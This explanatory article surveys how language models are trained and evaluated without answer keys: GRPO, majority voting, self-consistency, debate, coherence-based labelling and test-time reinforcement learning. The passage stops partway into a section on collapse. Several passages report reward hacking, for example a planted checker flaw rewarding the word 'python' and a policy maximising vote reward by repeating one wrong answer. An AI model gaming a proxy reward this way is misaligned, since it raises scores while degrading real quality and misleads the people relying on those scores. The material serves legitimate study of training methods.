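# Language-model reasoning on tasks without reference answers or automatic checkers

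## What it means for a task to lack an answer key

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Such models do much better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps before the final answer, which is called chain-of-thought or step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning can improve those steps further without anyone writing out solutions for the model to imitate. The model attempts many problems, a score separates the good attempts from the bad, and training makes the good ones more likely.

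The method needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often do this by comparing a number with the correct one or by running tests. Many of the tasks people give a model come with no such program, and some have no single right answer. Researchers who study reasoning without an answer key look for substitutes for the program, both to pick good answers and to train better models. They have not agreed on how much these substitutes can do. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), a study of rewards that come from a model's own majority vote, describes it as an open question when training without labels works.

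### Four situations

A rule can check some answers. The usual example is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US school competition in which every answer is a whole number, so a program can extract the number from a response and compare it with the key. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model with which the Chinese company DeepSeek popularised training on such checks. The training used answer comparison for mathematics and test suites for code. A rule can even check an answer that nobody has in advance. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of indefinite integrals. Finding one in closed form may be very hard, but a program can test a proposed one by evaluating it numerically at a few points.

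These checkers make mistakes, mostly by being too literal. *TinyV* (2025) lists pairs of equivalent answers that they fail to match, such as "f(x) = 2 x" and "f(x)=2x", which differ only in spacing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but that the checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average. Test suites for code tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong programs.

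In other cases a reference answer exists, but no rule can reliably compare a response with it. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physics question about the work needed to push a box against friction. The reference answer is 4.9 J, and a rule-based checker marked the model's answer of 4.9 N·m wrong, although a joule is a newton-metre. A table of units could fix that case, but no set of added rules will decide whether a paragraph on why a bridge collapsed gives the same cause as the reference paragraph. A person or another model has to compare the meanings. Whether a task can be checked by rule therefore depends on how good the rule is, and this varies by subject. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognise only 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions.

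Some questions have a correct answer that nobody knows. Suppose a teacher invents a counting problem and has not yet solved it. The answer is one whole number, and a program could instantly compare a response with it if anyone had worked it out. Sometimes an answer key is missing only because paying people to write and verify it costs too much. He et al. add that reliable answers become harder to get from anyone as models match or pass human experts in specialised fields, a problem that more money may not solve.

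The last situation differs from the others because the task has no single correct answer. Many different letters could reasonably ask a landlord to return a deposit, though some would be better than others, and one may be firm and accurate but leave out the date. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes open-ended tasks as ones where several outputs can be valid and each may satisfy only part of the request. Even a simple method like taking a vote among ten responses fails here, because voting requires some responses to match and ten letters will all be different.

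Researchers' labels for their methods blur these distinctions. "Verifier-free" training usually drops the checker but keeps the reference answer, and rewards the model for giving that answer a high probability. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) notes that several such methods widen the range of subjects, but only to those where a standard answer exists. "Unsupervised" and "label-free" more often refer to questions whose answers are missing or withheld. A method that works without a checker may therefore still need a reference answer, which would make it of no use for the landlord's letter.

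### Samples, and two uses for a score

A sample is one complete response, including the reasoning, that the model draws at random for a given prompt. A second sample from the same prompt may contain different reasoning and reach a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how much samples vary. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable next token, and higher values make it more likely to pick less probable ones. Researchers usually draw more than one sample. DeepSeek drew 16 per question during training, and Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew 64 for *TTRL*, a method that trains on majority votes.

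Once each sampled answer has a score, people can use the scores to choose among the answers, which leaves the model unchanged, or to train the model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts methods by this distinction, separating voting and selection by a verifier from training algorithms. The same score can serve both purposes. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that models that learn to score responses are used to select outputs as well as to train.

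DeepSeek's first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, shows both effects. Training raised its single-sample accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common final answer from 16 samples, a technique called self-consistency, raised accuracy to 86.7% with no further training.

If a faulty score is used to select among sampled answers, a mistake gives one user a wrong answer but doesn't affect later questions. In training, the mistake changes the model, which then generates the next batch of samples, and the same faulty score is applied to them. Selection, however, can only return an answer that some sample already contains.

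### Reinforcement learning with gold rewards

A gold reward is one that comes from a reference answer or a rule-based checker. In the simplest version, a response gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model being trained is called the policy. It is a probability distribution over responses, and training adjusts it to raise the average reward.

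Much of this research uses one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect on each problem. GRPO replaces that network with an average. The policy answers the same question several times, and each response competes with the others in its group. If the group has G samples, and their rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then a sample i with reward rᵢ has the advantage

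$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If the checker accepts two samples in a group of eight, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for each success and 0.0625 for each failure, for a total of 1.5. Dividing by eight gives a variance of 0.1875, so the population standard deviation is 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The positive and negative advantages cancel, since two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58, apart from rounding.

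The update then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the others, in proportion. Two brakes keep it from going too far. The algorithm compares each response's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and stops rewarding further change once that ratio leaves a band around 1. A penalty also grows as the policy drifts away from a fixed reference model. In full, GRPO maximises the average over many questions of

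$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

where ρᵢ is the probability ratio, ε sets the width of the band, D_KL measures the distance from the reference model and β sets the weight of that penalty.

Because the score is relative, a success counts for more when fewer samples succeed. If only one sample in eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. If four had succeeded, each would have had an advantage of +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats this as a trade-off of dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the samples get the same result. Some later variants of GRPO leave the division out. When all eight samples succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Gupta and Joshi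 note that such groups are common even when the checker is right.

When GRPO rewards only the final answer, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a response that reaches the right number through a faulty step has that step reinforced too. Gupta and Joshi describe GRPO as amplifying whatever the verifier accepts. The formula doesn't depend on where the rewards come from, so the arithmetic is the same if a vote, a confidence score or another model's opinion replaces the checker.

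### Counting successes

Two measures recur in this literature, and both use k samples per question. A question counts as correct under maj@k if the most common answer among the samples is correct, and under pass@k if at least one sample is correct. Each measure is reported as the percentage of benchmark questions that count as correct. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is correct, and researchers usually estimate it by averaging over several samples. Zuo and colleagues drew 16 responses to each question for their main results.

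Suppose the correct answer in the group of eight above is 113. Two samples end in 113, three end in 131, and the remaining three give 7, 96 and 240. Pass@1 for this question is 0.25. The question counts as a success for pass@8 because at least one sample gives 113, but as a failure for maj@8 because the most common answer is 131.

The gap between the two measures shows how much a better way of choosing among samples could improve results, but lucky guesses can inflate it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing gets at least one hit in eight tries about 90% of the time, so a high pass@8 is weak evidence that the model can solve such questions. And since nobody can tell which sample is correct without the key, pass@k measures whether a model's samples contain a correct answer, not whether a user would receive it.

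Comparing maj@k and pass@k before and after training can suggest what the training did. When DeepSeek trained its 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, maj@k rose on two benchmarks but pass@k did not. *DeepSeekMath* interprets this as a sign that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but did not give it new abilities.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

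When no gold reward is available, training has to use a proxy reward, which is any score that stands in for the quality people want. Majority vote is one such proxy, and on the same eight samples it gives a reward of 1 to the three responses that end in 131 and 0 to the others. The two correct responses now have an advantage of −0.77, the same as the lone response that ends in 96, while the three wrong responses that end in 131 have +1.29, so one update on this question makes the model a little worse at it.

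Reward hacking is a broader failure than a single bad vote. It occurs when training raises the proxy reward without improving the quality the reward stands for, or while lowering it. This can happen without any intent to cheat. If some feature of a response earns reward for the wrong reason, and the policy sometimes produces that feature, GRPO will make it more frequent. For example, a policy trained on votes can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

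A proxy's error rate matters less here than whether the policy can reproduce the error. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which researchers planted a flaw in the checker, so that the word "python" could earn a reward for a wrong response. Pass@1 ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. In another study they review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, against 75.9% without the flips. Random flips give the policy no consistent error to learn, though they did stop some other models from learning.

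DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in long training runs. It had to use them for general requests, but did so only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build, and leaves the problem unsolved.

### Hiding the answers

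Anyone who trains a model on a proxy reward needs a way to find out whether the training worked. Researchers commonly take mathematics problems whose answers they have, withhold the answers during training, and then use them to measure the results. Unlike problems nobody has solved, these have an answer key, but the training process doesn't use it.

For example, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, twice on the same problems, once with rewards based on the true answers and once with rewards based on the majority vote. They tested both trained models on three competition-mathematics tests, with 32 samples per problem. They measured test accuracy and also used the hidden answers to track reward accuracy, which is how often the vote gave a sample the same reward as the answer key would have. In the group of eight above, reward accuracy would be three out of eight, because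 the vote and the key agree only on 7, 96 and 240.

Early in training, the majority-vote run did at least as well as the run with true answers. Later, its test accuracy and reward accuracy fell while its proxy reward, the only one of the three that can be measured without an answer key, kept rising.

Zuo and colleagues went further by training the model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. To estimate the best that training could achieve, they also trained on the same questions with the true answers. The gain shows that the model improved on questions it had practised, not necessarily on new ones. In a separate test, they trained on one benchmark and scored the model on others, and found gains there too.

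In any experiment with this design, the answer key can influence the procedure even if it never enters the reward. A researcher who compares twenty settings by test accuracy, or reports the checkpoint from just before performance fell, has used the answers to make a choice that a user without them could not make. The problems are also unusually clean. To build their training set, Ma and colleagues had a model attempt each question eight times and discarded those it never got right, on the grounds that many were ambiguous or garbled. That filter needs reference answers, so a set of questions without them would still contain the broken ones.

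Whether findings from mathematics tasks with hidden answers carry over to tasks with no answer has to be tested separately. *SARL* (2026) tried one training method in both settings, on the same 4-billion-parameter model. Correct answers to the mathematics tasks could be counted using an answer key, but the open-ended tasks, which included requests for advice and analysis, had no such key, so any measure of success had to rely on human or automated judgement of quality.

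Judgements of responses to a task without an answer key can conflict. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong model judges that marked responses against a list of criteria preferred the model after training, while strong judges without the list preferred the model before training. In mathematics, the researchers could have checked the responses against an answer key to see which judges were right.

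## Agreement among a model's answers as evidence of correctness

Agreement among a model's answers can be measured without an answer key or a judge. If a model answers the same question many times and most of the answers match, the common answer seems more trustworthy than any single one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, built a method on this intuition. They reasoned that a problem usually has several valid ways to reach its one correct answer, while mistakes vary and are less likely to produce the same wrong answer.

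### Self-consistency

The method is self-consistency, the same vote that lifted DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME. With m samples, where sample i ends in the answer aᵢ, it returns the most common answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator is 1 when the sample's answer equals a and 0 otherwise. The reasoning does not appear in the formula. Two samples support each other if they end in the same number, even when their arguments have nothing in common or one of them got there by a lucky slip. In effect the vote estimates the total probability of each answer over all the routes that lead to it.

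In 2022, Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question from Google's PaLM-540B and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. They also weighted each PaLM-540B vote by the probability the model gave to the whole response, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than with counting, because nearly all the responses had similar probabilities. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat the plain count.

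Voting adds less accuracy to current reasoning models, mostly because they make fewer errors with one sample. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Althoubi's four reasoning models answered between 94.8% and 96.4% correctly with one sample, and a vote of eight added 1.1 percentage points on average. Four models that did not write out long reasoning started between 84.4% and 90.2% and gained 3.5 points. The vote removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. It still uses many tokens for each error it removes. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on problems from the same set from 98% to 99.6% by having a second model pick the most consistent of fifteen responses, which used about fifteen times as many tokens.

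Harder problems leave more room to improve on the majority vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 questions from 2025 and 2026 mathematics contests. A vote of 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the correct answer in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among them could have found it in the other 57%.

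### What more votes converge on

As the number of samples grows, the share of samples giving each answer approaches the probability the model assigns to that answer. The vote therefore converges on the model's most probable answer, which may or may not be correct. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put a bound on how fast this happens when the correct answer is the most probable one. With K possible answers and a lead of Δ over the strongest rival, N votes pick the correct answer with probability at least

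$$1-\exp\left(-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}-1\right)^2\right)\quad\text{for } N>\frac{K}{\Delta^2}$$

The correct answer does not need a probability above one half. It only needs to lead.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 35% and 25% of the time. In a second case, it gives the correct answer 35% of the time and the wrong answers 40% and 25% of the time. The table shows the chance that the vote is right in each case, with ties broken at random.

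| Samples | Correct 40%, rivals 35% and 25% | Correct 35%, rivals 40% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 16 | 52% | 35% |
| 100 | 71% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% |

In the first case, the probability that the vote is correct approaches 1 as N grows, though slowly. With a lead of only 0.05, the bound does not apply until N passes 1,200. In the second case, that probability approaches zero, although a single sample is right 35% of the time and a group of 16 contains the correct answer 99.9% of the time. Taking one sample therefore gives the best chance of a correct answer to that question, but a user cannot tell from the samples which case applies.

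A benchmark mixes questions that voting helps with questions that it hurts, so a rise in its average can hide losses on many questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, it raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered that chance on 65.7% of the questions. Both averages rose because large gains on a smaller number of questions outweighed the losses.

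In Bahuguna's data, strong agreement did not reliably identify the questions where voting is safe. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, which is barely better than guessing. These are weak models, and the test is very hard for them. Agreement is probably more informative where a model is usually right, but a user would have to know beforehand where that is.

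### Why samples from one model share errors

Separately drawn samples involve independent random choices, but their errors are still correlated because the same trained model produces every sample from the same prompt. If the training text repeats a misconception, or the model tends to misread "at least three" as "exactly three", most samples will contain the same mistake. Voting reduces the effect of random variation among samples but does not correct errors that most of them share.

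Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide. If a question has n wrong samples and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the probability that two wrong samples drawn at random agree is

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Of the six wrong samples in the earlier group of eight, three gave 131 and one each gave 7, 96 and 240. Only the repeated answer contributes to C, so C is (3 × 2)/(6 × 5), or 0.2. C would be 1 if every wrong sample gave the same answer.

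Althoubi then compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the figure for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The pattern held when Althoubi kept only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so it doesn't arise only because the questions a model still gets wrong with reasoning on are harder. However, reasoning made errors rarer, and questions where fewer than half the samples were right became 2.7 times less common.

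Polling different models helps only as far as their errors differ. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Identifying the best model required an answer key, so the fair comparison for someone without one is less clear. In mathematics, Ma and Zhang similarly found that adding a stronger model's votes to a weaker model's improved on the weaker model alone but did not beat the stronger model alone.

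Ma and Zhang got better results from a different kind of evidence, agreement among programs. They had each model write eight programs to solve the problem, ran them, and replaced the original vote only if at least six programs agreed on another answer. This corrected 2.59 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no correct votes wrong. Eight further rounds of ordinary reasoning from the same model almost never changed the vote. Ma and Zhang did not isolate why the programs' errors overlap less with those of written reasoning, but perhaps it is because programs don't make arithmetic slips, though they can still encode a misreading of the question.

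### Agreement between free-text answers

Using agreement as evidence of correctness assumes that a program can tell whether two answers match. Wang and colleagues noted that self-consistency could extend to free text with a good measure of whether two responses agree or contradict each other.

One approach is to have a model compare responses in pairs and group two together if each implies the other. "The bridge failed because its bolts corroded" and "Rusted bolts brought the bridge down" would count as one answer with two votes. The answer with the most votes is selected. The spread of responses across groups, called semantic entropy, measures uncertainty and is zero when all the responses mean the same thing. For code, a program can run each candidate on the same inputs and group those with the same outputs. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer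 Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) avoids asking a model to compare each pair. Instead, the model produces a numerical summary of each response, and the method uses these summaries to select the response most consistent in meaning with the others.

Better grouping of answers does not help detect errors that all the samples share. Althoubi describes an experiment by Tan and colleagues on questions where all fifteen samples meant the same thing and were wrong. Semantic entropy scored 0.46 at flagging these errors, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.88 for errors on which the samples disagreed.

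The other approach has a model do the whole comparison. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the responses into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. On GSM8K, with eight responses from PaLM 2-L, this scored 90.2%, compared with 90.4% for an exact vote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automated grader accepted 67.7% of the selected free-text answers as truthful, compared with 62.1% for a single response at temperature zero.

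However, the model only approximates a count, and not always well. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell with 16 responses, which Chen and colleagues attribute to long prompts and poor counting. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) gives two examples of the same prompt. The model compared the responses step by step on a mathematics question, but chose one without any analysis on a coding question.

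### An essay question

Suppose a student asks a model whether the printing press caused the Reformation, and the model writes ten essays. Seven argue that the press spread a movement with deeper causes, two argue that the press was decisive, and one argues that preaching mattered more because most people could not read.

The ten essays, like the letters to the landlord, all differ, so grouping them by meaning under a strict rule produces no winner. A looser rule that compares only the theses gives groups of seven, two and one. The vote then picks the first thesis but doesn't identify which of the seven essays argues for it best, and they may differ a lot in quality. Universal self-consistency does return a single essay, presumably one that shares the most points with the rest. The essay on preaching will probably lose under either method, even if it has the best evidence, because it is unusual.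 If all ten essays repeat the same wrong date, neither method will detect the error.

Agreement among essays measures how typical each one is of the model's output. When a question has one answer, the typical answer is often correct, but a typical essay may just be conventional. Comparing essays can still help identify details to check, such as a date or quotation that appears in only one essay out of ten.

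Chen and colleagues did not test essays, but one of their results on summaries suggests the same thing. On summaries of government reports, the score for word overlap with an expert's summary was 38.8 for a single summary, 40.2 when the model picked the most consistent of several, and 42.4 when it picked the most detailed. Changing the criterion therefore helped more than adding the consistency check had. Word overlap is a crude measure and may favour longer summaries. Still, somebody had to decide that detail mattered, because this could not be learned from agreement among the samples.

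### Debate against plain voting

In ordinary voting, a model generates each answer without seeing the others. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) proposed letting the samples interact. Several copies of a model answer independently, then each reads the others' responses and may revise its own. After a few rounds, a vote determines the final answer. The hope is that a sound argument from one copy will change the others' answers, so a correct answer could win even if few copies gave it at first. Debate outperformed single responses on all six tasks in the paper.

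But three copies debating for three rounds produce nine responses, so debate should be compared with a vote of nine. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, using 23 open models and 100 questions per task.

| Task | One response | Debate, 3 copies × 3 rounds | Vote of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
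| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the last difference between debate and voting was statistically significant, and it favoured voting. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because each copy has to read what the others wrote. In the transcripts, debate did correct errors, and helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one, but voting on the same number of independent responses worked as well.

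To explain this, Choi and colleagues model each copy's belief as a set of counts, and each answer the copy reads adds one to the matching count. Suppose a copy starts with counts of 4 for the correct answer and 6 for the others, which is a 40% belief in the correct answer. It then reads five answers from copies with the same belief, of which two will be correct on average. Its expected belief becomes (4 + 2)/(10 + 5), which is still 40%. The belief in this model is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates can move the belief toward or away from the correct answer, but the average change is zero.

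This argument is weakest in assuming that a copy only counts the answers it reads. A copy that could recognise a better argument would shift toward the truth on average, which is the purpose of debate. In Ferreira and colleagues' transcripts, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones, which suggests that this happens to some extent. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct responses more influence than wrong ones, but that requires some sign of which responses are correct.

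*Think More or Read More?* (2026) proves, under its model of accuracy, that debate within a fixed token window cannot beat self-consistency unless reading the other responses raises what a copy of the model is capable of, because tokens spent on reading can't be used for reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) points out that messages between copies can't contain more information about the answer than the full context from which the copies wrote them. An ideal reader would therefore do at least as well with the full context, but real models use long contexts imperfectly, so a short message could help them more in practice.

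Most comparisons at equal budgets agree with the table. *PACE* (2026) reviews several and cites one in which self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of settings. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of diagnosis from clinical notes, is an exception. Self-consistency used about 19,000 tokens per note and barely improved on a single response, while panels with assigned roles used about as many tokens and did clearly better. The study attributes this to self-consistency drawing every response from the same prompt. But a simple majority vote in the same study came close to the best panel with less than half the tokens, so there is still little evidence that discussion itself helps.

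### Agreement across questions

Voting measures agreement on one question at a time. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses agreement across a whole set of questions. The method starts with claims that need a true or false label, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B", and searches for the combination of labels that fits together best according to a pretrained model.

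The score for a labelled set D has two parts:

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each claim xᵢ, the model sees every other claim with its label and assigns a probability to the label yᵢ. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the sum and I(D).

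Suppose a model labels four claims true or false: 17 × 3 is 51, 17 × 3 is 41, 12 × 4 is 48, and 12 × 4 is 58. If the labels follow the arithmetic, the model can infer each label from the other three, say with probability 0.9. With α at 50, the score is 50 × 4 × log 0.9, or about −21. If the labels are right for one problem and reversed for the other, no single rule explains them, and at a probability of 0.5 each the score drops to about −139. Labels that are all true are also easy to predict. At a probability of 0.95 each, and with the two contradictions counted once in each direction, they score about −14, which is higher than the score for the correct labels.

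For this reason the algorithm repairs contradictions directly instead of relying on the penalty. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most probable, and resolves any contradiction by choosing the consistent labels with the best score. It keeps the change if the total score rises. To avoid getting stuck early, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on.

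Training on ICM labels worked nearly as well as training on true labels. A Llama model trained on ICM labels judged GSM8K solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for one trained on true labels. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On Alpaca, a set of paired responses ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness, training on ICM labels gave 68.0% accuracy, and training on labels from individual human annotators gave 65.5%. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic model did the scoring.

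ICM can only find ideas that the pretrained model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model didn't associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem.

Follow-up work by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues makes the main results look less remarkable. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100%. Much of the gain seems to come from making clear to the model what the task is. When they enlarged the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, training on true labels gained roughly ten points of accuracy, while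 the label-free methods they tested mostly gained nothing. They did not run ICM itself at that size. When they tried to reproduce ICM on Alpaca, label accuracy climbed to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search finished. They also found that the TruthfulQA test leaks information about the true labels, because its consistency rule uses them to decide which answers must share a label.

A coherent set of labels can track the wrong property, much as a vote can settle on the wrong answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several label-free methods, including one related to ICM that uses less compute, on data where truth was not the most prominent feature. When the task was to sort political statements by factual accuracy, most of the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.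 In another test, which mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, none of the methods was reliably confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics.

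## Agreement and confidence as training rewards

Training on the majority vote is meant to make a single response more accurate, so that a user no longer has to generate many samples for every question. A model's confidence in its own responses can also replace the answer key. But training changes the model that produces the votes and confidence scores, so a signal that correlated with correctness at the start may stop doing so.

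### Training on the majority vote

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the method of Zuo and colleagues, repeats four steps on a set of questions without answers:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.
3. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
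4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the responses. The next time the question comes up, the updated model does the voting.

The name refers to training on the test questions themselves. Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately for each benchmark, and the table gives single-sample accuracy before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
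| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

A model trained on labels from its own majority vote can become more accurate than the original model's majority vote. On every benchmark where Zuo and colleagues made the comparison, a single response from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often than a majority vote over 64 responses from the original model. They attribute this to repeating the vote during training, since a better model produces more accurate labels for the next round. On MATH-500, the trained model was also nearly as accurate as the same model trained on the same questions with the true answers.

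The method worked best where the model was already fairly capable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 45.4 percentage points on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500 and 16.8 points on the hardest. Its average response to the easiest questions also fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so some of the gain may have come from finishing within the limit rather than from better mathematics. The limit can't explain all of the improvement, because a DeepSeek model that had already been through extensive reasoning training, and had a limit ten times as high, still improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on the AIME.

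### Right rewards from a wrong vote

Suppose the true answer to a question is 12 and eight samples give 10, 10, 10, 12, 12, 7, 9 and 15. The vote makes 10 the pseudo-label.

| Answer | Samples | Reward from the vote | Reward from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7, 9 and 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Although the pseudo-label is wrong, the samples that end in 7, 9 and 15 still get the correct reward, because they match neither the pseudo-label nor the correct answer. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". If the winning wrong answer has a share w of the samples and the correct answer has a share c, the share of correct rewards is 1 − w − c, which here is 1 − 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.375. This share rises as the wrong answers become more scattered.

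On the AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers were initially so scattered that the most common one accounted for only 16.6% of samples. The vote picked the correct answer for 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were right. All the rewards are right when the vote is right, so about 87% must have been right on the questions where it was wrong.

That figure overstates the quality of the training signal. In the group of eight, the three correct rewards are all zeros for wrong answers, and the update still makes 10 more likely and 12 less likely. With 64 samples, if a wrong answer wins with four votes and the correct answer has two, 91% of the rewards are correct, but the update still favours the wrong answer over the correct one.

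Lucky hits also become rarer as the answers converge. If training increases the number of samples that give 10 to six out of eight and leaves one that gives 12, only one reward in eight is right. Once all eight samples give 10, every reward is wrong, and because the rewards are all equal, the question has no further effect on training. Multiple-choice questions start closer to this point because wrong answers can spread across only a few options. This may be one reason TTRL gained so little on GPQA Diamond, where its largest gain in the main experiments was 4.9 points.

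### Collapse

TTRL's training sets were small. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied almost the same procedure, called self-rewarded training, to larger ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 responses per problem. They tested the model on competition problems it had not trained on.

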